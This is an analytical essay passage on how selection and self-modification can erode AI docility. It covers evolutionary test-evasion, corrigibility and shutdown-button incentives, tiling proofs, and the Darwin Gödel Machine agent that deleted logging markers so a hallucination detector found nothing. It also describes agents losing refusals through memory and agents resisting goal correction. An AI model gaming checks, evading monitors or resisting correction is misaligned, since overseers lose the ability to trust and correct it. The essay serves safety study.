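Suppose an inspection passes 1 per cent of ordinary non-docile machines but 50 per cent of one unusual variant, perhaps because that variant behaves well in the inspection hall. The variant is then fifty times as likely to pass as other non-docile machines. If it starts as one in a thousand of all non-docile machines, and the two kinds otherwise reproduce equally well, it will make up 5 per cent of them after one inspection, 71 per cent after two and 99 per cent after three. By then, the share of non-docile machines that the inspection catches will have fallen from about 99 per cent to about half.

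The variant may still fail to displace the docile machines, because it loses half its number at each inspection. If every docile machine passes, the variant spreads only if it would otherwise have more than twice as many offspring as the docile machines. But a later variant that passes 95 times in 100 needs an advantage of only a little over 5 per cent.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a similar case, which the computer scientist Charles Ofria encountered in Avida. Avida programs that perform certain tasks run faster and so copy themselves faster. To study how programs become robust to mutation, Ofria had to stop them from getting faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise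 again.

Ofria found that he had been giving the programs the same inputs in every test. The programs had evolved to respond to those inputs by not copying themselves, and they copied quickly everywhere else. He then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but programs evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test and could copy faster after passing.

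A program that made exact copies of itself did not face the test again, so a single 50 per cent risk could bring a lasting advantage. If that advantage were 10 per cent per generation, the line would make up the loss in just over seven generations. If every copy had to take the test, the line would die out. The same concern applies when a developer tests an AI model once and then runs millions of copies.

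Ofria eventually stopped relying on the separate test. He instead tracked copying rates along each lineage in the normal environment and removed any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors. Operators could monitor robots at work in the same way, although a copying rate is much easier to measure than willingness to accept shutdown, which may be tested only once in a machine's life.

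One variant can also disable a screen for all the others. In one experiment, GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, scored programs by comparing their output with target files. One program deleted the target files when it ran, after which it and all its competitors received perfect scores. Researchers fixed this and similar problems by changing the scoring or forbidding certain behaviour.

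The collection doesn't show how often such cases occur, because its editors chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions partly for their surprise value. But they think the most common surprise in the field is probably selecting for something other than what the researcher intended. None of the programs understood the test, so evasion doesn't require intent.

### The comparison with antibiotics

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry generalise from bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics. In the passage Boudry quotes, they argue that any containment measure that is not completely effective selects most strongly for getting around it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds pests and pesticides as a second example.

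Selection does favour variants that escape control, but only if such variants exist. Bacteria are so numerous that a resistant mutant may well be present before treatment starts. With Ellery and Eiben's error correction, a lunar population of 1.6 million machines would contain one or two new copying errors, and most errors would not help a machine avoid control. Imperfect control can therefore work for a long time if there is little variation for selection to act on. Humans have eradicated smallpox, though Boudry points out that it is the only infectious disease they have eradicated, despite centuries of effort.

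Combining controls also helps, for the same reason that doctors treat some infections with several drugs at once. If one machine in a million can get past inspection, one in a million can do without salt, and the two abilities arise independently, only one in a trillion can do both. Operators can easily undermine that independence. If they supply salt only to machines that pass inspection, a machine that deceives the inspector also gets the salt, so one change defeats both controls.

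AI systems may not have to wait for the right mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares them to bacteria that acquire resistance by copying genes from quite different bacteria. A language model could in principle work out what it needs to keep spreading, find code that provides it, and add that code to itself. A low rate of copying errors would then give much less protection, and operators would have to control what the system can add to itself.

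### Parasites in Tierra

Ofria imposed his own rule on the programs, but nobody chose which programs would reproduce in Tierra, a computer world that the biologist Tom Ray built in 1990. Its programs copied themselves in a shared memory, with occasional errors, and the system removed the oldest programs and those that produced the most errors. Ray expected to tinker for years before anything interesting evolved, but *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that complex communities appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

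Some programs lost the code for copying themselves and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. They found it by matching short patterns called templates, a little like a key fitting a lock. These parasites were shorter than their hosts, so copying them took less computation. Hosts with different templates were immune until parasites evolved ways around this. Then hyper-parasites appeared, which captured parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves. Other programs evolved to run some of their identical neighbours' code as well as their own, which benefited both. Cheats also evolved that captured processor time as it passed between these programs.

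The parasites show a weakness in protecting docility by tying it to reproduction. In von Neumann's scheme, a machine with a fault in its copying unit normally has no offspring, so a designer might make the copying unit work only if the machine is docile. But a Tierra parasite has no copying code and still reproduces, because it uses a neighbour's. A robot whose copying unit has locked could likewise spread if other robots would build from its tape. Machines would therefore have to build only from their own tapes.

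The abstract of *Evolvable AI*, which The Living Library reprints, claims that without human control, selfish replication "reliably" produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Tierra supports this, but Ray designed its instructions to tolerate errors and evolve easily, which Freitas and Merkle advise designers of replicators against. Its programs also had no docility to lose, because no person gave them orders. They are good evidence that selection removes code a program can do without, but whether a machine can do without docility depends on how it is built.

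### Robots that hide food and robots that share it

Simulated robots in a breeding experiment evolved to withhold information that their neighbours could have used. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, put the robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Robots gained points for time near food and lost points for time near poison. Each robot could also emit blue light, which the others could see.

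The researchers ran 100 groups of ten robots for 500 generations in each of 20 separate populations. In each generation, they bred from the top-scoring 20 per cent. The robots flashed at random at first, but as they got better at finding food they gathered around it, so blue light became a sign of food. This put the robots already there at a disadvantage, because only eight of the ten could feed at once and newcomers sometimes pushed others away. The information in the blue light peaked in generation 16 and then fell sharply. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to flash near food than near poison.

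The robots never evolved complete concealment. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never flashed near food, but 11.2 per cent flashed there more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues explain that as the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so flashing near food was less of a disadvantage and selection against it weakened.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes two other tactics from related experiments. Some robots flashed near the poison, which misled competitors that had evolved to associate blue light with food. Others kept lighting up after finding food but drove behind it, where competitors could not see the light.

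The robots were hiding food from one another, not from the experimenters, but the result still matters for human control. Eiben and colleagues worry that robots that transmit less operational data might have more offspring, and Mitri's robots did transmit much less near food when doing so lowered their scores. This was a breeder scenario in which the selection criterion rewarded feeding but not being informative. The researchers could have added points for flashing near food, and a breeder who wants data from robots would likewise need to reward them for sending it.

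Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, found conditions in which selection favours the opposite behaviour. Each group of eight simulated robots pushed food items to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep the reward, or it could give up the reward so that the other seven shared one between them. Biologists predict the outcome with a rule that W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Altruism spreads if

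rb > c

where c is the cost to the altruist, b is the total benefit to the others, and r is their genetic relatedness, which is 1 for clones and 0 for robots no more alike than random members of the population.

Waibel and colleagues tested five levels of relatedness (r) against five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b). For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 populations of 200 groups for 500 generations. The robots began by sharing about half their items. Altruistic sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b, and fell close to zero among unrelated robots. When r equalled c/b, sharing drifted up in some populations and down in others. The researchers used simulation because hundreds of generations would be impossible with real robots. They had previously transferred evolved controllers to real robots, which behaved similarly.

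People are not related to robots, so we have no reason under Hamilton's rule to expect robots to make sacrifices for them. But operators could arrange for obedience to benefit a robot's relatives. Suppose they switch off a batch of eight identical robots whenever one of them ignores an order. A robot may lose an hour's work by obeying, but its seven clones would lose much more if it disobeyed, so selection should favour robots that obey. The arrangement would fail if batches mixed unrelated robots, because the obedient ones would then be protecting competitors. Relatedness could also work against the operators, because clones that cover for a disobedient clone would spread under the same rule. The NASA team feared something similar when it discussed favouritism towards kin.

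### Hendrycks's argument about competition

These experiments took place in small artificial worlds. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that the AI industry is becoming a similar setting. He expects companies to give AI systems more decisions as long as the results are good, and to drop checks that have found nothing wrong for months. Customers will also give their systems different limits, so one company may tell its system never to break the law while another tells its system not to get caught.

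The system with the weaker limit has more options. It may rarely break the law, but it earns more for its owner when doing so is profitable. The owner then uses it more widely, and competitors copy it or lose business. The same reasoning applies to systems that persuade their owners to leave them running or to remove an off switch as an unnecessary risk to reliability. Hendrycks expects less scrupulous systems to outcompete any that developers build to put people first.

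"Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends to be selfish. Hendrycks also defines inheritance loosely, counting a new model as inheriting from an old one if it imitates the old one's behaviour, or if developers reuse the old architecture, data and training environments. The speed of change depends on the number of generations, and he suggests that AI systems could eventually go through several within minutes.

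He bases the claim that evolution needs no biology on the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is a system's docility (1 if docile, 0 if not), w is its number of successors, and a bar marks a population average. The covariance Cov(w, z) is negative if docile systems have fewer successors. E(w Δz) is the average change in docility from each system to its successors, weighted by w. It is positive if developers make successors more docile than their predecessors.

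Suppose 90 per cent of systems are docile and the rest have 10 per cent more successors. Selection alone lowers the docile share to 89.1 per cent in one generation. Developers could restore it to 90 per cent by successfully retraining about one in twelve of the non-docile successors. In the equation's terms, Hendrycks argues that the covariance is negative and that competition will stop developers from offsetting it. He gives reasons for this and some openly hypothetical stories, but does not estimate the size of the disadvantage. He also accepts that enough economic and international coordination could prevent the competition that drives the process.

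Boudry replies that people select AI systems for obedience and helpfulness, as breeders did with dogs. On this view the covariance is positive. Boudry and Friederich add that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In typical natural selection, traits pass from parents to offspring and change in small steps. AI developers borrow ideas from competitors, replace whole designs at once, and can partly foresee what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich think that the more developers direct change in these ways, the less natural selection explains it.

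Foresight makes a difference. Ofria changed his rules each time the programs got around them, which nobody does for bacteria that evolve in an unwelcome direction. But the Price equation has no term for intention, and a trait spreads just as fast when people choose it knowingly. A company that buys the more profitable system without asking why it is more profitable contributes to a negative covariance, even though the purchase is deliberate. Boudry's reply therefore works for the parts of docility that buyers notice, but leaves open what happens to the other parts.

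### Selection without a breeder

In Hendrycks's scenario, companies still choose which systems to keep, but even that control disappears in the ecosystem scenario of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. AI variants copy themselves, compete, and borrow useful code from one another with little or no supervision, and those best at persisting and copying themselves spread. Such a system would need computers to run its copies and would have to copy itself faster than people deleted it.

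Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves in laboratory tests. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but think it could allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

A self-copying system could do harm without being more intelligent than people. The HUN-REN Centre's announcement gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but manipulates the mammals it infects. According to the announcement, an efficient self-copying system would also eventually divert resources that people need to survive, because AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources.

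Boudry thinks it plausible that some self-copying systems will eventually escape, by accident or deliberate release. He agrees that they would be very hard to eradicate, since each attempt would favour the copies best able to evade it, but he does not think this would be the end of the world. Malware writers and defenders have been in an arms race for decades, and although new viruses often gain a temporary advantage, defenders catch up long before every computer is infected. Similarly, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely kill all their prey. He thinks only a system that improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond could win permanently.

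The malware comparison is weaker than it looks, because Boudry and Friederich list most computer viruses as cases of reproduction without a source of variation. Some viruses alter their own code, as Boudry notes, but defenders have mostly been competing with human programmers. The defenders' record is good evidence that self-spreading software need not overrun the world's computers, but it is much less informative about software that evolves. After decades, nobody has eliminated malware either, so the record is not reassuring where even one uncontrolled lineage would be too many.

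Boudry notes that humans drove several large animal species to extinction, which is an exception to his rule about predators. He answers that those animals were dim, while feral AI systems would have to compete with loyal ones. The defence against feral systems therefore depends on the loyal ones. They would need considerable freedom to act to hunt down other AI systems, and they would have to remain docile through generations of improvements made to keep up with their targets.

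There is also disagreement about how soon this could happen. *Evolvable AI* warns of a "Wuhan moment", but Boudry objects that the virus behind Covid-19 came from a lineage that had been evolving to spread for hundreds of millions of years, while AI systems have always been under human control. Müller and colleagues reply that they meant that people knew before the pandemic how new animal viruses could reach humans, and could have regulated those routes more strictly. This is a reasonable argument for regulating early, but it doesn't address Boudry's point about how long evolution takes. Hendrycks's emphasis on generations instead of years partly addresses it, if the copies vary enough for selection to act on them.

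### Whether feral lineages stay tame

An escaped lineage would have docile ancestors. One reader of Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* argues that this would protect us, because any AI outside human control would be feral rather than wild and should keep much of the docility that people selected for. The reader compares it to feral dogs, which may be more aggressive than pets but still wag their tails and are more likely to lick a person than to bite. The reader cites no studies, and dogs are a favourable example because a feral dog that lives on scraps may still benefit from tolerating people.

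The earlier arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long tameness could last once it no longer helps its carriers reproduce. If individuals that lack docility have 10 per cent more offspring and start as one in a million of a feral lineage, they will make up half of it after 145 generations. For dogs that breed at the age of two, this would take about 290 years. For programs that copied themselves every hour, it would take six days, but only if the copies varied and the less docile variants passed on the difference.

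Behaviour can also change before any evolution. Feral cats' kittens have much the same genes as house cats, but they usually grow up afraid of people unless someone handles them early. The same could happen to robots whose docility depends on daily contact with operators.

Recalling the escaped machines would itself select against docility. Suppose the makers order 10,000 escaped copies to shut down and 99 per cent obey, leaving 100. If those 100 merely failed to receive the order, they are as docile as the others were, and repeating it may work. If they ignored it because of an inherited difference, the makers have removed the docile part of the population and left the rest with less competition. It would be safer to track down and disable the copies without relying on their cooperation, before they build others.

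Docility can survive even when it reduces fitness, if a lineage can't lose it without losing something essential. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a case of this in Aevol, another computer model of evolution. Researchers let digital organisms evolve the ability to secrete a substance that helps their neighbours, at first with only a small fitness penalty. When they increased the penalty, most populations quickly lost all their secretion genes, but some kept them, even when the researchers repeated this second stage many times from the same starting population. In those populations, the secretion genes often overlapped with genes for essential metabolism, so a mutation that stopped secretion was likely to damage metabolism too.

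A designer could try to protect docility in the same way, for instance by having the circuit that receives orders from Earth also time the steps of construction. A random fault in the circuit would then usually stop the robot from building. This protects only the parts that both functions share, and a machine that could redesign its own circuits might move the timing to a new circuit and leave out the receiver.

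## Self-modifying systems that must keep their own goals

A machine that can redesign its circuits or rewrite its code determines what its next version will be like. Random errors matter less than its deliberate changes. If its goals give it a reason to stay docile, it can check every change for its effect on docility, which no error-correcting code can do.

### Why a system would protect its goal

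Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system that acts to achieve a goal will also protect that goal. It evaluates a change to itself like any other action, by how well the change would serve its current goal. If a chess program replaced its goal of winning with the goal of collecting stamps, its next version would win fewer games. The program's goal is still to win when it evaluates this change, so it rejects the change.

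Omohundro expects almost all advanced systems to protect their utility function, the rule that gives each outcome a number. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. He also discusses exceptional systems that would try to change theirs.

*The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a talk transcript from Self-Aware Systems, predicts that self-improving systems will start by making their goals explicit. It gives the example of a chess player that should also play checkers and has to decide how to weigh the two games. Docility could be lost at this stage. If a system has a vague habit of deferring to people and leaves it out of its written utility function, it will then protect a function that doesn't include docility.

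In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the argument and found that it depends on how an agent calculates the value of its future. In their model, each action has an ordinary part, such as a chess move, and a part that sets the agent's utility function for the next step. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before.

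In one example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A "hedonistic" agent evaluates the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but assumes that it will keep acting as it does now, whatever it changes. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts how its modified self will act.

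Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent now earns an average of 0.5 per step. After the change, it would play carelessly and earn 0.1 per step. Keeping the goal is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. The three agents value the change differently.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent to it and might make it by accident. Only the realistic agent refuses, because it counts 0.5 for the current step and then predicts that it will play bad chess for a long time.

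Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its goal, every later policy it adopts will serve the original goal equally well, even if the agent can make any modification at any time. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that one of the best policies leaves itself unchanged, which is also true of ignorant agents. The new theorem covers all the best policies, so it doesn't matter how the agent breaks ties between them.

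The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, which is hard to know when rewriting complicated code. It covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a later version might act badly after a fault makes it do something it did not choose. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the chess program to report false wins, since that changes the agent's input, not its utility function.

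### A kept goal can cost docility

A realistic agent protects its goal, even a mistaken one. If its makers try to correct an error in its utility function, the agent will resist, because the correction makes things worse by its current function. Everitt and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of realistic agents. They add that an agent meant to keep learning what its makers value may rewrite itself to stop learning. Goal preservation therefore works against docility unless docility is part of the goal.

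In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) tried to write docility into an agent's goal. A corrigible agent in their sense must accept correction and shutdown, must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself and creates other agents. This last requirement extends corrigibility to later generations, because the agent may build only agents that are corrigible too.

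"Corrigibility" studies a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. One utility function, U_N, rewards the agent for doing its normal job, and a second, U_S, rewards it for shutting down properly. The obvious design has the agent maximise U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does.

Suppose the agent needs a helper, such as a digging machine, and can build it with or without a receiver for the stop signal. Fitting the receiver reduces normal utility by one unit. If someone presses the button, a helper without a receiver will keep digging, which has a utility of −1,000 under U_S.

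| | Helper with receiver | Helper without receiver |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| U_S if somebody presses it | 0 | −1,000 |

If there is a 10 per cent chance that someone presses the shutdown button, the helper with a receiver has an expected utility of 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 0 = 89.1, and the helper without one has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so the agent fits the receiver. But it would also give up to 9.9 units of utility to make sure nobody ever presses the button, since its expected utility would then rise from 89.1 to 99. If the designers set the reward for shutdown too high, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, possibly by behaving so badly that people press it.

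Utility indifference, a method that Soares and colleagues adapt from their co-author Stuart Armstrong, removes both incentives by compensating the agent. If someone presses the button after the agent has taken action a, the agent receives U_S plus

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

where E means the expected value. The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it gains nothing by interfering. It will also still shut down when told to, because f(a) is fixed by then and only U_S depends on what it does next.

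The compensation fails when the agent chooses its helper. For the helper with a receiver, the compensation is 99 − 0 = 99, so the total after a press is 99. For the helper without one, the compensation is 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, so the total is −1,000 + 1,100 = 100. The agent therefore expects 99 from the first helper and 100 from the second, however likely a press is, and it leaves out the receiver. If somebody presses the button, the agent stops but the helper keeps digging.

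Making U_S harsher does not help, because the compensation grows by the same amount. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not accept even the smallest loss of normal utility to keep its successors obedient. They apply this result both when the agent rewrites its own code and when it builds helpers. Such an agent could preserve its utility function exactly, as Everitt's realistic agents do, and still produce a first successor that is not docile.

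The formula is also flawed because it gives the agent an incentive to get itself shut down whenever the news is bad. Suppose the agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. But if the agent first builds an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the formula values this plan at 10.

Soares and colleagues considered other repairs. Armstrong's version avoids the failure with helpers, but its agent acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles. An agent penalized for building agents without buttons would still have a reason to look for designs that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. An agent that had to preserve shutdown at any cost might use enormous resources to check its button repeatedly. It is also unclear what shutdown should mean for an agent halfway through constructing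 a building, where stopping the machinery at once could endanger people nearby. They concluded that the problem remained wide open. Others have claimed that corrigibility would repair itself over generations, but an agent built on utility indifference would have no incentive to make the repairs.

The example suggests a precaution. The agent leaves out the receiver because doing so takes slightly fewer resources, so engineers could make the docile design the one that takes the fewest, for instance by supplying ready-made controllers with receivers built in. If removing the receiver took one unit of resources, the same agent would leave it in place. This would work until the agent found a controller of its own that took fewer resources.

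### Approving a successor by proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed in 2013 that an agent should approve a successor only after proving that it meets the agent's own standards. They called such agents "tiling" because the same pattern repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that when all the agents share the same axioms, trusting a successor means being able to prove that whatever it concludes will be true, which is very difficult.

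Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. "Safe" could include leaving every off switch in working order. The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T, and reasons as follows:

1. The successor will take an action b only if it has proved in T that b is safe.
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. Therefore, anything the successor does will be safe.

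The agent has to prove the second step in T for every action b the successor might take. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove a statement of this form only if T can already prove that b is safe.

His proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself, "If T proves S, then b is safe." If T proves S, then T also proves that it does so, and from the two it proves that b is safe. This reasoning works inside T, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves that b is safe". Combined with the second step, "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe", this gives "if T proves S, then b is safe", which is S itself. So T proves S, also proves that it does so, and therefore proves that b is safe.

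This argument holds for any b. If T could prove the second step for every action, it could prove that any action is safe, including disconnecting the off switch. This is the Löbian obstacle. The agent could avoid it by checking each of the successor's future actions in advance, but that is impossible if the successor is more capable than the agent, and successors are usually built to be more capable.

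One way around the obstacle is to give the parent a stronger system than its child. Let T₁ be a basic system T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁ can then approve a successor that uses T₀. A founder that uses T₁₃ can start a chain of thirteen approved generations, each able to prove less than its parent. The last generation uses T₀ and cannot approve any successor that relies on proofs in T₀. The chain runs out much as the tail of blank cells does in Ellery's generation counter, although here the limit is unwanted.

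Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discussed replacing the number with a variable. Every generation could then run the same code, although each generation's guarantee would still extend roughly one step less far than its parent's. They regarded their methods as a partial solution. Engineers could also prevent the system from modifying the part that approves successors. The system would then never need to trust a rewritten version of that part, but it could never improve its standards of proof either.

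Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this and defines trust as not preferring to modify another agent when given the opportunity. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them trusts its later selves.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Their first theorem covers an agent that settles its response to every possible situation in a single decision. This agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, but they find the result unsatisfying because the agent has no later decision to trust. A harder theorem covers an agent that decides each case as it arises. All it knows about its later choices is that it will make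 them by the same rule, and it doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself either.

The harder theorem needs strong assumptions. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one situation and may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows for errors in that estimate. If the agent's error is at most ε, no modification can look more than ε better than staying unchanged. The agent is sure to tile in the long run only if its error shrinks to zero uniformly across all possible modifications as it learns.

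These theorems rule out a strict preference for change, but the agent could still accept a change it rates as equally good. They also don't show that docility tiles. Demski and colleagues note that a desirable property generally won't tile by itself, because the argument that it tiles depends on the rest of the agent's design, and every property used in that argument has to persist too. They say that tiling theorems have a long way to go before anyone can draw significant practical advice from them.

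### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program, the Gödel machine, that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite increased its expected utility. Nobody has found a practical way to build it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the answer to even a simple question, such as whether a coding agent would benefit from a new testing tool, depends on how the agent's language model was trained. They therefore test rewrites by experiment instead of requiring proof.

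The system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies the logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. High-scoring agents and those with few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance. The language model's weights never change, so the agents inherit only the surrounding code.

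After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the founder. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. When the founder made all the modifications, instead of leaving them to its improved descendants, progress soon tapered off. The gains carried over when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the founder scoring 19 per cent and its best descendant 59.5 per cent. A harmful change in the code could presumably carry over to a new model just as easily.

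Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and monitored the changes. They found no evidence of harmful behaviour, but the benchmarks did not measure docility. The archive keeps only agents that can still edit code, which protects their ability to reproduce but leaves their docility as unprotected as the docility unit in von Neumann's machine. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if the benchmarks omit safety, the process could amplify misalignment over generations. They suggest giving the system an unmodifiable part that can halt the rest.

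A smaller experiment produced a clear case of disobedience. The language model sometimes wrote a fake record of a test it had not run, including a passing result. Zhang and colleagues gave the system the task of fixing this problem. They had the code add special markers to the log whenever the model used a tool, so finding those markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool's output. They tested each agent on three tasks and scored it from 0 to 2.

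In a run of 150 rounds, agent 96 scored 1.67 through real improvements, such as deleting claims about tools it had not used. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but the model could still invent results. The agent had removed the code that wrote the markers the detector looked for, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector found nothing.

The agents could not see the detector's code, and when they could, this kind of cheating was more frequent. We can't tell from one such agent how common the problem is, but it shows that a system can reward disobedience while trying to make itself more honest. If an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, agent 114 would be about a fifth more likely than agent 96 to have offspring, other things being equal.

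*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system that extends this method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. It guides its search with a measure taken over whole clades, each made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. A developer could apply the same idea to docility by preferring agents whose descendants accept correction, since a test of the parent alone might not predict whether they will.

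In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not alter the program that chose parents and kept the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can edit their own self-modification procedure and achieve gains across several fields. Such a system is closer to the self-rewriting machine that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had in mind, though it lacks the proofs. Its developers have fewer fixed places to put a safeguard when it can edit more of the procedure.

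### Agents that lose safe habits through experience

An agent can also change itself by learning from its work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied whether such agents become less safe without anyone attacking them. They called harmful, unintended changes "misevolution" and looked for them in an agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow.

The largest measured change came from memory. A coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on software problems for three rounds and saved summaries of the strategies it had used. With these summaries in its prompt, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share that it carried out successfully rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded. The model's weights had not changed, so deleting the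 summaries should bring the refusals back.

Agents also learned bad shortcuts from memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback. In one, a medical agent that had learned to reassure people told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action that had worked before over the interests of the user or the business. The researchers had written the histories to be misleading, so the rate may be lower in ordinary use.

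Every model tested scored lower on safety after training itself on tasks it had generated. Shao and colleagues measured the safety of two of these models every ten steps over 200 training steps and found a gradual decline. An agent that operates a computer lost its habit of refusing harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites that it had previously avoided. This damage is harder to undo than a bad entry in an agent's memory, because it is in the model's weights. Developers would have to restore an earlier copy and give up what the agent had learned since.

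Agents created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76 per cent of cases, and failed to reject malicious tools from the internet nearly 93 per cent of the time. These results show less about change over time, because there was no earlier version of the same agent for comparison. The agents could have had this weakness from the start.

Refusing harmful requests is also only loosely related to docility. An agent that stops refusing becomes more obedient to its user but less obedient to the developer who trained it to refuse. The results show that a trained disposition can fade without anyone intending it to. But nobody in these tests tried to correct an agent or shut it down, so the results don't show whether acceptance of shutdown would fade as quickly.

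Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested how long a trained habit lasts when experience rewards the opposite. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B to use a coding tool on mathematics problems. They trained one version with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and another with GRPO, with rewards for correct answers and for using the tool. The agents then worked through easy problems, with a growing record of their results in the prompt, and then hard ones.

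Using the tool lowered the agent's score by 0.5 units compared with answering directly. A correct answer added 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore raised the expected score only if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or 10 on a hard one. An agent that learned from easy problems had good reason to stop using the tool, and it applied that lesson to hard problems too.

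| Model | Tool use on hard problems, at start | After five rounds | Accuracy at start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| With DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| With GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The version trained with GRPO lost 40 percentage points of tool use and ended with lower accuracy than the model that had no extra training. Han and colleagues conclude that strong training can make the later collapse worse. The fall in tool use is too large to be due to chance, but the difference in final accuracy might not be. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 157 problems, which would give a standard error of about 4 points, so a final accuracy of 45 or 49 per cent is hard to distinguish from 50.

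In their other experiment, Han and colleagues used eight agents that could see one another's choices. In each round, every agent decided whether to collude. If at least t agents colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20 per cent; otherwise it shrank by 20 per cent. The capital of agents that did not collude stayed the same. The researchers had trained some of the agents, this time based on Qwen3-8B, not to collude. With t set at 4, training cut the collusion rate from 76.8 per cent to 57.1 per cent with DPO and 35.7 per cent with GRPO.

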